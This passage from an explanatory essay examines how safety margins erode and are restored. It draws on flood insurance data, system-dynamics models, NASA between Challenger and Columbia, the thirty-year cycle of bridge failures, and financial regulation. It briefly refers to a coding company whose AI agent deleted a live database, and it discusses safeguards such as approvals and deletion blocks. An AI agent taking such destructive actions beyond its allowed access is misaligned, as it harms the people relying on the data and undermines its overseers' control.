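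Flood insurance offers a cleaner measure, though of households rather than organizations. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked insurance purchases across the United States and found that they jumped after a flood and then declined steadily to their old level. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy the insurance from a federal programme, and a flood in their home does not raise their premium. Most communities also have decades of flood records, so one more flood adds little to what people could already have known about the risk. A change in purchases is therefore a reasonable sign of a change in how worried people are.

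Gallagher compared the number of policies per person in each community with its level in the year before the flood, adjusting for state trends. The number was 8% above that level in the year of the flood and 9% above it the year after, and it remained detectably higher for nine years. When a second flood hit the same community, the jump and the decline happened again, which is closer to an observed cycle than anything in the drug study. But with a rise of only 9% at the peak, most households did not change what they did even just after a disaster.

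Purchases followed much the same course whether the flood's damage per person was above or below the median, which seems at odds with the experiments on severity. The two results may be compatible if severity matters mainly for whether people notice a flood at all. Every flood in the data was serious enough for the president to declare a disaster, and local television stations ran about three times as many flood stories when one hit their area.

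Television coverage also affected communities that had not flooded. In those that shared a television market with a flooded community, purchases rose by about a third as much, and the effect lasted six years. Within a market, neither distance from the flood nor a similar flood history made a difference, although a flood in a similar place might seem more relevant. Households appear to have responded to hearing about a flood, with little regard for what it implied about their own risk.

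It is less clear whether people forgot the flood or moved away and newcomers who had never known about it took their place. Insurance purchases rose after a flood, then fell back quickly in communities with growing populations but stayed close to the higher level in shrinking ones. This suggests that newcomers are part of the explanation. Yet counties where many people moved in did not differ significantly from those where few did, and Gallagher had no data on individual policies to settle the question. Companies have the same difficulty working out why a lesson has been lost. Reminders may help staff who have stopped thinking about an accident, but someone has to tell newcomers that it happened.

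Newcomers had official information about flood risk. In a summary of his work, Gallagher points out that homeowners neglected floods from many years ago despite detailed maps of the risk. A company's careful report on its deleted database may have just as little effect on people who joined later.

### What fades and what lasts

Many of the repairs that follow an accident need continuing attention or money and lapse without it, like an insurance policy that has to be renewed every year. Others stay in place until someone removes them. The coding company could choose from both kinds after losing its database.

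| Repair | What keeps it in place | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer approves every command | Her attention, every few minutes | She stops reading |
| A reviewer has the power to delay releases | Her salary, every year | Managers cut the post or overrule her |
| A written rule keeps agents off live systems | Someone to enforce it | Exceptions become routine |
| A technical block prevents deletion | Little, until someone changes the system | The agent gets another route to the data |
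| Backups are out of the agent's reach | Occasional tests | Nobody checks that they work |

A single failure can produce some repairs that fade and others that last. After a drug company receives a boxed warning, it runs extra trials and publishes extra articles, but these taper off as its attention moves elsewhere. The warning stays on the label, where doctors can read it long after the managers who dealt with the problem have left. This difference may help reconcile the drug study with the launch study, if the launch study's estimate is roughly right. Engineers who redesign a faulty valve after a failed launch have made the next rocket safer, even if the organization goes back to worrying mainly about its schedule.

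Written procedures are less durable than they look. After Challenger, NASA added staff and strengthened its safety procedures, but Polidoro reports that the learning faded as avoiding launch delays became more important. A procedure carried out under time pressure depends on people's attention almost as much as an informal habit does.

Statutes usually remain law, but they too have to be enforced. American law requires flood insurance for some new buildings in high-risk areas if they have federally backed loans. Gallagher notes that the requirement is not widely enforced, and he calculates that 97% of homeowners with flood insurance bought it by choice. The government has kept the law for decades, while most insurance coverage has risen and fallen with people's memories of the last flood.

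Physical protection comes closest to lasting by itself. A dam needs maintenance, but it holds back water whether or not anyone downstream remembers a flood. Its protection also depends on conditions staying roughly as its designers expected. Software is especially vulnerable to this problem because its conditions change quickly. For example, a block on deletion commands does little once somebody allows the agent to run any Python program.

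One way to make a fading repair last is to change what happens when nobody acts. Gallagher suggests multi-year insurance contracts or automatic renewal, which would hold purchases near the level they reach just after a flood. The coding company could similarly restore approvals without an end date and require a senior manager to sign any decision to drop them, although the engineer might still stop reading the changes before approving them.

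Making a repair permanent also makes any mistake in it permanent. Gallagher qualifies his suggestion for this reason, noting that most homeowners pay 30% to 40% more for insurance than their expected losses and that some may buy too much of it after a flood. The problem is probably worse for rules, because support for them is strongest just after an accident, when people may not yet know what caused it. A company in this position can safely move its backups out of the agent's reach in the first week, because that will help whatever the cause was. It has more reason to wait for the investigation before setting permanent rules about who approves what.

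## Models that turn erosion and repair into cycles

Few of the organizations described so far had a second serious failure while researchers were studying them, so their records can't show whether erosion and repair form a repeating cycle. A model can show what such a cycle would require. Some models produce repeated cycles, but in others the swings gradually fade out, or accidents eventually stop leading to any restoration.

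### A hazard rate that resets

The simplest model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Just after a repair, a company's hazard rate is 1% a year. It then doubles every two years as checks lapse. When an accident happens, the company repairs everything, the hazard rate returns to 1%, and the process starts again. If t is the number of years since the last accident, then

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d),

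where h₀ is the hazard rate just after a repair and d is the doubling time.

The chance of getting through T years without an accident is e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over those years:

H(T) = (h₀d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1).

The median gap between accidents is the value of T at which that chance is one half, which means that H = ln 2. Solving for T gives

T = d × log₂(1 + (ln 2)² / (h₀d)).

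With h₀ = 0.01 and d = 2, the fraction is 0.48 / 0.02, or about 24. The base-2 logarithm of 25 is about 4.6, so the median gap is about 9.3 years. By then the hazard rate has reached 25% a year.

The company would get little warning from its own accident record. After five years, its hazard rate is nearly six times what it was just after the repair, but 87% of companies in this position would still have had no accident.

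Accidents in this model come at random, but the pattern can be called a cycle because the gaps between them vary less than they would under a constant hazard rate. The middle 80% of gaps last between 4.4 and 12.7 years. With a constant hazard rate and the same median gap, the middle 80% would last between 1.4 and 31 years. Someone would need a long list of accident dates to tell the two patterns apart, and few organizations have had enough serious accidents to provide one.

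A company that wants longer gaps could make its checks lapse more slowly or make each repair more thorough.

| Case | Hazard rate after a repair | Doubling time | Median gap | Hazard rate at the median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% a year | 2 years | 9.3 years | 25% a year |
| Erosion at half the rate | 1% a year | 4 years | 14.8 years | 13% a year |
| Half the starting hazard | 0.5% a year | 2 years | 11.2 years | 25% a year |

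Halving the starting hazard helps little. A company that starts at 0.5% reaches 1% after two years and then follows the same path as before. Each further halving adds about two years to the delay. Halving the speed of erosion stretches the whole path, but the gap between accidents less than doubles, because the company also spends twice as long at each level of danger.

This ranking would reverse for a system that is very dangerous even right after a repair. If the hazard rate started at 20% a year, the median gap would be 2.3 years. Halving the erosion rate would lengthen the gap to 2.7 years, and halving the starting hazard would lengthen it to 3.5, because most accidents would happen before erosion had raised the hazard much.

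The model also depends heavily on the repair being complete. If each repair left the hazard rate twice as high as the previous repair did, the first three median gaps would be 9.3, 7.4 and 5.6 years. The company would still respond to every accident, and an observer might see a cycle, but safety would decline from one cycle to the next.

The model doesn't explain why a cycle happens, because it assumes both the erosion and the reset. To explain the cycle, a model would have to make the hazard rate depend on what people notice and do.

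### Attention that follows errors

In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, Liu and Triantis (2024) built a model of this kind from Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler's account of drug companies. They used system dynamics, which represents an organization by its stocks (accumulated quantities) and the flows that increase or decrease them.

The firm in their model has a stock of attention, A, and a stock of safety knowledge, K. In simplified form, attention changes at the rate

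dA/dt = E × (A* − A) / g − A / f,

where E is 1 in a month with a serious error and 0 in any other month, A* is the level of attention that managers aim for after an error, g is the time attention takes to build up, and f is the time it takes to fade. When nothing goes wrong, the first term vanishes and attention drains away.

Attention determines how much the firm focuses on safety, S, through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

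S = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(A − N))).

Here N is the normal level of attention and α is how sharply the firm's focus responds when attention departs from it. Knowledge then moves towards S with a delay, τ, which can be longer or shorter depending on whether knowledge is growing or shrinking:

dK/dt = (S − K) / τ.

Finally, knowledge reduces the monthly probability of a serious error, P:

P = γ × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−p(K − χ)))).

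The probability of an error is at most γ and falls as knowledge grows, reaching half of γ at the safety threshold χ. The parameter p sets how steeply it falls. Each month the simulation draws a random number to decide whether an error occurs.

In these equations, an error raises attention, attention builds knowledge, and knowledge makes errors less likely. With fewer errors, attention fades, knowledge declines, and errors become more likely again.

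In their first runs, Liu and Triantis imposed a single error in month 20, at one of three severities. Attention jumped at once and then declined. Knowledge rose more slowly, kept growing after attention had peaked, and then declined too. Worse errors produced higher peaks. These runs show learning and forgetting, but they could not have shown a cycle because the researchers had fixed the date of the only error.

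They then let attention respond to the probability of error, replacing E with P in the attention equation. The run began with an error probability of 3.5%. Attention and knowledge rose and fell several times, but each swing was smaller than the last, and the firm converged to a steady state with slightly more knowledge than it started with.

A firm like this has the unusual advantage of being able to respond to its own risk before an error occurs. As knowledge declines, P rises a little each month, and attention starts to recover while the problem is still small. Because knowledge takes time to build, the firm overshoots, but by less each time.

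A firm that responds only to actual errors gets much less information. With an error probability of 3.5% a month, it has a 43% chance of going two years without an error. During those years E stays at zero, so attention fades in the same way whether the risk is steady or climbing. When an error does occur, attention jumps. The firm can't stay at the balance point even if it reaches it, because holding attention steady would take a small increase every month, and errors cause large increases only occasionally.

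For this reason Liu and Triantis conclude that in real organizations the oscillation "never dies away". They don't demonstrate this with a long run of the model, but it seems to follow from their equations. The swings would have no fixed period, because their timing would depend on when errors happened to occur.

In these equations, the occasional large pushes average out across many firms to about the same as small monthly ones. An industry's average attention to safety could therefore look steady while every firm's attention rose and fell. Researchers would have to follow individual firms to see the cycle.

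Liu and Triantis also compared a firm that puts safety first (χ = 0.2) with one that puts profit first (χ = 0.8). The profit-focused firm had the higher probability of error and ended up with more safety knowledge. In this model, firms gain safety knowledge only from errors, not from testing their systems or studying other companies' accidents, so the result isn't evidence that careless firms understand safety better.

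Liu and Triantis acknowledge that the model has not been tested against real data, and they suggest surveying managers and staff over time to measure attention and knowledge. The model treats every serious error alike, although a new kind of error would probably attract more attention than a familiar one. The speeds in the model are not measurements, and the researchers divided the time that attention takes to build up by 16 for technical reasons, so the model is not a reliable guide to how many months a swing lasts. They built the model from an account of oscillation, so its agreement with that account shows that the account is coherent, which is useful but weak evidence that it's true.

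### The confidence trap

Liu and Triantis modelled a single firm responding to its own errors. Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024), in *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices*, added a regulator who must decide how far to trust the firm. They wanted to explain man-made disasters without relying on regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that oversees it. In their account, the operator and regulator cooperate for ordinary practical reasons, and a long period without disasters leads them to cooperate too much.

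The documentation of their model, *Supplement S1*, describes five feedback loops. The loops begin with the minor failures that new equipment usually has. Engineers learn from each failure, so these routine failures become rarer. With the published values, they start at about 0.27 a month, and the rate falls quickly at first and then slowly. People draw the wrong conclusion from this improvement.

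The operator and the regulator judge the risk largely by these routine failures, with a delay of about two years. As perceived risk falls, the regulator's trust in the operator, T, rises. The regulator then becomes more willing to let the operator relax the measures that would stop a serious event from turning into a disaster. The supplement calls these measures the disaster prevention capacity, C. With the published values, it moves over about two years towards a target of

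C* = 1 − 0.625 × T.

Complete trust would therefore lower the target from 1 to 0.375.

Meanwhile, the operator gives up some safety for productivity, and the industry's standards gradually become outdated as technology and uses change. Routine failures are what prompt people to update the standards. The delay in updating is 12/F months, where F is the number of routine failures a month. That comes to 44 months at the start and ten years once there is only one failure every ten months. The gap between ideal and actual safety is

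G = 1 − O × I,

where O is the safety of the operator's work and I is the safety level of the industry's standards, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Another variable, L, follows this gap with a delay of about two years. The supplement calls it the likelihood of a disastrous event.

A disaster happens when L exceeds C, and its size is

D = 100 × max(0, L − C).

A disaster is certain once L rises above C and cannot happen while L is below it, so L doesn't work like a probability despite its name. A given set of values in this model always produces a disaster in the same month, whereas luck plays a part in the reset model. A disaster raises perceived risk and makes the whole industry review its practices, which improves O and I. A whistleblower who goes public when G passes 0.72 has a similar but much weaker effect.

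In the ten-year base case, safety slowly declines from the start. A whistleblower speaks out around month 52 and prompts a small review, but it is not enough to prevent the disaster, which comes around month 63 or 64. The industry's drive to re-examine its practices then peaks and fades over the next 30 months or so, leaving safety much higher than before. According to the supplement, the improvement will erode over time, but conditions remain safe enough until the run ends.

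The loss of prevention capacity alone would eventually cause the disaster. If O and I both start at 0.7, the supplement's figure for initial safety, G is already 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. Even if neither O nor I ever got worse, L would climb towards 0.51, and C would sink below that level if trust stayed above about 0.78. Trust would get that high because routine failures become rare. The regulator's mistake is to treat fewer routine failures as a reason to give up protection against a different kind of event.

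The equations represent the operator's drift less convincingly. The supplement describes an operator who keeps pushing for productivity while all seems well. With the published values, however, the rate of drift is F × O / 12, so the push weakens as routine failures become rarer. Any later decline in the operator's safety must come mainly from the outdated standards. That may happen in some industries, but Rasmussen had in mind a pressure that continues however smoothly the work is going.

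The base case has only one disaster, so it shows one round of erosion and repair and at most the beginning of another. The run may be too short to show a second disaster. If the second took as long to develop as the first, it would come around month 127, just after the run ends.

Another run in the supplement gives some indication of what would happen next. It starts with safety at the theoretical maximum of 1 instead of 0.7, perceived risk high and trust low, which is roughly where a perfect repair would leave the industry after a disaster. The better start slowed the drift towards disaster but did not otherwise change the course of events, much as a more thorough repair only postponed the next accident in the reset model. After a real disaster, trust might return even sooner, because routine failures would already be rare. The model would therefore probably produce repeated disasters if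 run for long enough, but the supplement contains no run that shows this.

The first disaster is hard to avoid in the model. Bhardwaj and Akkermans raised and lowered each of the 12 most influential of its 43 parameters by 10%, and a disaster still occurred in all 24 runs. Larger changes, such as much less cooperation or earlier whistleblowing, could delay the disaster or prevent it within the ten years. But they may only have postponed it, since in one of these runs C was down to 0.45 at the end and L had reached 0.43.

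Bhardwaj and Akkermans chose the values to reproduce the history of a particular airline disaster, so it's no surprise that the results consistently include a disaster or that small changes don't prevent it. Like Rasmussen's cases, the supplement includes no comparison with operators and regulators who cooperated closely for decades without a disaster.

### When accidents stop restoring the margin

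Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's diagram of boundaries into a simulation, treating cost and workload as a single boundary. Under pressure to improve performance, the simulated organization drifted towards the edge of safe operation, as Rasmussen had described. Cook and Rasmussen had already described a small cycle within Rasmussen's model. When work crosses the margin, people correct it immediately, but if no accident follows, the work moves back towards the margin. The simulation supports the logic of this account, but it has the same limitation as the other models that researchers built from a description and then checked against that same description.

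Dulac, Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that a cycle in a simple model can disappear from a more detailed one. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005), they began with a small model of NASA's shuttle programme. In it, launch successes raised expectations and made the programme look safe, while budget cuts and complacency reduced the work on safety. Risk rose unnoticed, and the model had what they called "an inherently oscillating behavior".

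They thought they could learn little from such a simple model, so they built a larger one with nine connected parts, including launch rates, staff skills, ageing equipment and incident investigations. NASA wanted to know whether its new Independent Technical Authority, a body meant to protect safety decisions from budget and schedule pressure, would work. The researchers ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the values that described the authority by up to 30% in either direction.

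In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a very long time. The authority slowly became less effective as people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere. In the detailed example, a serious incident or accident came around month 850, after about 70 years, partly because the equipment had aged. This is erosion followed by failure, but it happens too slowly for anyone working there to experience it as a cycle.

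In the remaining runs, the authority started well and then collapsed. Accidents became frequent, and each one brought new resources for safety analysis, as the theory of restoration predicts. By then, however, the people in charge of safety had lost the credibility and authority they needed to restore the safety margin with those resources. They also had too many problems to investigate properly. They began issuing many waivers (permissions to fly without meeting a requirement), and risk kept rising.

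This result depends on feedback that the simpler models leave out. In the reset model, a company can carry out any repair it needs, no matter how long it has neglected its checks, whereas in the larger NASA model, prolonged neglect also damages the ability to repair. The NASA model contains many quantities that are hard to measure, such as credibility and the quality of safety analysis, and the researchers had not tested its forecasts against what the authority went on to do. Even so, it is a good reason not to assume that the next accident will restore the checks that the last one restored.

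### Conditions for a lasting cycle

If an organization can still repair itself after an accident, whether it keeps cycling depends first on forgetting, which here means anything that weakens the repair over time. If the hazard rate in the reset model stayed at 1% a year, the median gap between accidents would be 69 years, and danger would not build up in between, since a company would be no more likely to have an accident in its thirtieth quiet year than in its first. Repairs that last without much attention therefore do more to end a cycle than repairs that fade.

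Delay also matters, because an organization that could correct each lapse immediately would never stray far from a sensible safety margin. In Liu and Triantis's model, knowledge keeps growing after attention has peaked and keeps declining after the risk has begun to rise, so the firm's defences reflect an earlier level of danger. In the confidence trap, trust and prevention capacity respond slowly, and serious rebuilding starts only after the disaster.

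Delay alone probably can't sustain a cycle. The firm that could respond to its own error probability had the same delay in building knowledge, but its swings died out. Liu and Triantis name the delay in a firm's response as an important influence on later swings, but none of their runs varies only this delay, so the size of its effect is unclear.

Rare signals can keep the swings going. A firm that had twenty minor errors a month, all caused by the same weakness as its serious ones, could estimate its risk fairly well from the count and adjust its attention almost as if it knew the probability. A firm that has only one serious error every few years, and no minor ones, has nothing to count for most of that time.

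But more data will help only if they concern the right danger. In the confidence trap, the regulator receives a steady supply of accurate information about routine failures, which is misleading because these failures become less common as the risk of a disaster rises. A coding agent's success rate on ordinary tasks could mislead a company in the same way.

The last condition is constant pressure to spend less time on safety. Without it, people might still forget checks, but they would have less reason to drop the ones they remembered. Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, found that this pressure can do damage even if it doesn't grow. They simulated 36 months at an organization where staff had to fit safety procedures around their other work, and managers demanded stricter compliance whenever incidents became too common.

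In Lyneis and Madnick's model, when the workload rose permanently by 5%, staff cut corners for a while and incidents increased. Managers reacted, the organization added capacity, and the incident rate returned almost to its old level. Lyneis and Madnick then kept the average workload at its original level but let it vary at random. This did more harm than the permanent increase, although there was less work in total. Whenever a backlog built up, staff skipped some procedures to clear it, and the organization gradually began to base its staffing on the shorter time each task now took. This left even less time for safety when the next backlog arrived.

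A permanent increase in work had been a clear signal to managers that they needed more people. The random variation was not, and each lapse was too small to prompt a strong response. The managers' interventions sharply improved compliance, but the improvements did not last. Lyneis and Madnick regard an oscillating incident rate as a sign that an organization is moving from one crisis to the next with short-term fixes.

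The researchers also gave the simulated organization the ability to learn from incidents, which made its rules more effective. If safety had a low priority, most of this benefit eventually disappeared, because staff had better rules but followed them less often. Even when learning was extremely effective, almost all of the gains eroded. This complicates the idea that organizations cycle because they forget, since staff in the simulation could know what to do and still not have time to do it.

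Lyneis and Madnick's model represents a generic organization, and its runs are too short to show a series of major accidents. Its results fit Rasmussen's view that everyday pressure erodes safety margins, but they built that pressure into the model, based on earlier studies of workplace safety. More usefully, they found that the erosion stopped when managers planned for enough staff to follow every rule even during busy periods, though each employee then completed fewer ordinary tasks. A company could accept that drop in productivity more easily if its competitors did too, which is why people who model AI markets focus so much on what rival developers do.

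## What the history of spaceflight, bridges, finance and aviation shows

Models can produce cycles of erosion and repair, but the dates of accidents don't show whether real industries go through them. Even if a system is equally dangerous on every run, its accidents will come at irregular intervals and people will make repairs after each one. Anyone looking back will see a quiet period, a disaster and a burst of reform, although the danger never changed. To show that a safety margin eroded, historians need evidence from the quiet period, preferably recorded before the accident.

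### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, gives the fullest account of what the agency did before and after the Challenger accident.

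Engineers had seen the joint behave unexpectedly on earlier flights. NASA and the booster's manufacturer neither tested it adequately nor fixed it, and their managers came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. NASA was also trying to fly more often, which left it short of spare parts and training time. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called NASA's safety system "silent".

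NASA stopped flying for 32 months while it redesigned the joint. It moved control of the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to its headquarters in Washington, where it also set up a new safety office. A White House committee later put the cost of the recovery at $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. The restoration was incomplete. The commission had wanted the new office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

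The cuts began in early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed. NASA announced that it would save 3% to 5% of the shuttle budget each year for five years, in response to a perception that it had overreacted to the commission and added too many layers of inspection. Over the following decade, the budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power and the workforce shrank.

| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 |
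|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA staff and contractors | 30,091 | 23,625 | 18,068 | 17,462 |
| NASA staff only | 3,781 | 2,596 | 1,777 | 1,718 |
| NASA staff at headquarters | 120 | 32 | 10 | 12 |

A workforce can shrink without reducing the safety margin. An outside review in 1994 found that NASA had made the first cuts mostly through efficiencies that did little harm to the programme. Later cuts were more controversial. In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended much less NASA oversight and a smaller safety organization. NASA's own safety advisory panel replied that this assumption "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to protest against plans to stop government and contractor teams from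 checking each other's work.

NASA accepted the committee's advice and in 1996 gave much of the shuttle's daily operation to a private company. It also returned control of the programme to Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme from headquarters, resigned over the move to Houston. He had argued that the existing arrangement had worked for ten years without a mishap. Both he and Kraft's committee relied on the shuttle's record, the committee to justify relaxing and O'Connor to justify leaving things alone, but there were too few flights to support either view strongly. NASA flew 87 missions between the two accidents. Even counting all of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.4%, or one in 29, on the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight.

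NASA began to correct itself before the second accident. After two close calls on a flight in July 1999, a review team warned of "success-engendered safety optimism" and found that pressure to cut costs was eroding risk management. NASA stopped cutting jobs in 2000 and started hiring. Annual spending on shuttle upgrades, which had fallen from about $455 million in 1994 to $175 million in 1999, rose to $380 million by 2002. That year a new administrator moved control of the programme back to headquarters.

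Near misses had therefore led to partial restoration without a disaster. Rising operating costs had already led NASA to cut its five-year plan for upgrades by a third, and the need to finish the International Space Station was adding to the pressure on the launch schedule. In February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way home, after foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam, and that several practices from before Challenger had returned. It also found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had the tools for a better assessment.

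The repairs after Challenger lasted for different lengths of time. The new joint held on all 87 missions. Control from headquarters lasted about ten years, and the willingness to pay for extra inspections lasted little more than the first three years of flying. The investigators evidently expected attention to fade again. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that they had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, so they recommended an independent engineering authority, whose prospects Dulac and colleagues later simulated.

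These documents show that NASA cut its checks and that people inside and outside the agency objected at the time. They don't show that the cuts caused the second accident. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had reported estimates of the shuttle's reliability between 97% and 99%. At 98%, it calculated, there was an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. If the risk had stayed at 2% throughout, the chance of 87 flights without a loss would have been

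0.98⁸⁷ ≈ 17%.

A gap that long would have been somewhat lucky but not remarkable. Over the 113 flights through Columbia's last, a constant risk of 2% per flight would have produced 2.3 losses on average, and there were two. The accident dates therefore fit a shuttle that was equally dangerous throughout, as well as one that became safer after 1988 and then more dangerous. Two accidents are too few to distinguish these possibilities, so the case for erosion at NASA depends on the budgets, staff counts and warnings from the years between them.

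### Bridges and the thirty-year interval

In 1977 Paul Sibly, a doctoral student in London, and his supervisor Alastair Walker proposed that major bridge failures follow a cycle of about thirty years. They had examined 143 accidents, according to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*. The engineer Henry Petroski later popularized the idea, and his 2004 article in American Scientist reviews the main cases.

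| Year | Bridge | What the designers had stretched or overlooked | Years since previous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Spans of almost 100 feet, made by joining cast-iron beams end to end | – |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Wind perhaps five times as strong as the designer had assumed | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | A record 1,800-foot span for a cantilever, a bridge whose arms project from its piers | 28 |
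| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | An unusually narrow and slender deck on a suspension bridge | 33 |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girders, which collapsed during construction | 30 |

The proposed explanation is that engineers develop a new form of bridge cautiously, find that it works, and then build it longer or lighter, which shrinks the safety margin even though nobody removes a check or breaks a rule. Over time they forget the assumptions and limits of their design methods. An effect that was negligible in smaller bridges becomes important in a larger one, and the bridge fails because someone has, in Sibly and Walker's words, "extended the design method once too often".

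Some cases fit this explanation well. The government inspector who passed the Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked its design but virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be standing. In the nineteenth century, John Roebling studied the collapses of early suspension bridges and added diagonal cables to his own to resist the wind. Later designers thought these cables redundant and left them out. By the end of the 1930s the decks of several new suspension bridges were moving unexpectedly, and in 1940 a wind of 42 miles an hour destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

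The Tay and Quebec collapses are weaker examples. The Tay Bridge was the longest in the world, but none of its spans exceeded what engineers had built before. The head of the official inquiry thought the bridge was badly designed, badly built and badly maintained. At Quebec, the engineer in charge never visited the site. Careless work would explain much of both collapses, whether or not the profession had grown complacent.

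Engineers often responded to these failures by switching to a different kind of bridge. After the Tay disaster, they built the massive cantilever bridge over the Firth of Forth partly to restore public confidence. Its success led others to copy it, and the designers at Quebec tried to build a longer one. When that bridge collapsed, engineers turned to suspension bridges for the longest spans. The profession could therefore remember each disaster and still have another, because engineers had become confident in a new kind of bridge before they knew its limits.

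The interval itself needs a separate test. Five accidents that struck at random would rarely be as evenly spaced as these. If the first and last dates are held constant and the other three could fall anywhere between them, the chance that all four gaps last at least g years in a period of T years is

(1 − 4g/T)³.

With g = 28 and T = 123, this is about 0.0007, or 1 in 1,400, so random timing is a poor explanation, provided that the dates did not influence what went on the list.

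Selection is a better one. If the 143 accidents in the original study covered the same 123 years, there was more than one a year, enough to assemble an evenly spaced list at almost any interval. Choosing only famous collapses narrows the options but still leaves room for judgement. The list leaves out several British suspension bridges that marching soldiers or the wind brought down in the nineteenth century. Equipment World's *ASCE offers study on causes of bridge failures between 1989 and 2000* describes a study of more than 500 American bridge failures over about twelve years. Floods and scour, the washing away of the riverbed around foundations, caused almost 53% of them, and collisions and overloading another 20%. Most of these failures have no bearing on the theory, which concerns designers who stretch a proven form. Someone still has to decide which collapses qualify, which is hard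 to do fairly after noticing a pattern.

A prediction avoids this problem. In 1993 Petroski suggested that the next major failure would come around 2000, probably in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers. Engineers were making these bridges longer, and the cables had begun to vibrate. But engineers fitted dampers, and by 2004 no completed bridge of this type had collapsed dramatically.

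Petroski then argued that two footbridges had fulfilled the prediction. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris swayed alarmingly when it opened in 1999, as did the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000. Their designers had overlooked the sideways push of people walking. Once a deck began to move, pedestrians fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. This was a good example of a neglected effect becoming important, but neither bridge collapsed, and London's reopened in 2002 after engineers modified it.

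When a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that the date "might still be in the range". A range of seven years on either side of the expected date covers about half of every thirty-year cycle, so a failure at a random time would have about a 50% chance of fitting the prediction. Sibly and Walker themselves admitted that the interval might be a coincidence. The next test is due around 2030 and will be informative only if people agree beforehand on what counts as a major failure.

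The evidence that engineers overextend successful designs is stronger than the evidence that they do so at regular intervals. Spans and widths were recorded before the bridges fell, but researchers worked out afterwards which changes in these dimensions had reduced the safety margin. Like Rasmussen's set of disasters, the list of bridges leaves out designs that engineers extended without a failure, and cable-stayed bridges may turn out to be one of these.

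### Rules after financial crises

Financial regulation is easier to date because legislatures record when they pass and repeal laws. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, the law professor John Coffee (2018) describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve". A crisis angers the public and produces strict legislation, but as attention moves elsewhere, the financial industry gradually gets much of it weakened or repealed.

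One full cycle began with the stock-market crash of 1929. In 1933 Congress passed the Glass-Steagall Act, which stopped commercial banks from underwriting securities, a business that had exposed them to losses and conflicts of interest. The Federal Reserve began loosening the restrictions in the 1980s, and Congress repealed them in 1999. The next great American financial crisis came in 2008, and Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. The crisis came nine years after the repeal, so the timing alone doesn't establish that the repeal helped cause it.

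The retreat from Dodd-Frank was much faster. Coffee dates the shift towards deregulation from 2012. The law had regulated banks with at least $50 billion in assets more closely, and by 2018 Congress had raised that threshold to $250 billion. The economist Jihad Dagher wrote in ProMarket that the Senate voted for the relaxation during a period of record stock prices, after the House had failed to get a more radical bill into law. One set of restrictions lasted more than half a century and another weakened within eight years, so the cycle has no fixed period and resembles a sine curve only loosely.

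Coffee's explanation relies less on forgetting than the accounts of NASA and the drug companies do. He borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, well-organized groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. Banks stand to gain a lot from a looser rule and can pay people to argue for it year after year, whereas each depositor has too little at stake to organize. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), an earlier version of the argument, adds that a crisis changes the balance because ambitious politicians become willing to take on the work of organizing the public. Once the crisis has passed, the banks regain their advantage even if everyone remembers what happened.

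Europe is a partial exception. It reformed more slowly after 2008 and arguably did less, but by 2018 it had undone far less. Coffee thinks this is because no single party or election can take control of European policy, so lobbyists can't get a reform reversed by persuading any one person or party. If he is right, institutions that delay a reform can also make it harder to undo.

In *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018) looked for the same pattern in ten booms and crashes, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing crisis. In almost every case, governments loosened rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the crash. Britain's Bubble Act of 1720 restricted the formation of companies that sold shares to the public, until Parliament repealed it in 1825 at the height of another bubble. The Act is a little doubtful as an example of restoration, though, because Coffee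 notes that the South Sea Company itself supported it as a way to suppress competitors.

Dagher also reports that staff numbers at American bank regulators jumped around 1990, fell almost continuously until the mid-2000s, and rose again after 2008. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, the budget stopped growing in real terms during the boom of the late 1990s and grew rapidly after the crash. Like NASA's workforce figures, these are measurements from before the failures, but they need similar care. The jump around 1990 came from closing failed savings banks, so part of the later decline may just reflect the end of that job.

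Such figures can be misleading. In Ireland, spending on central bank staff rose throughout the boom, while the government openly promoted a "light-touch" approach to regulation. More people were supervising, but they may have been less inclined to interfere.

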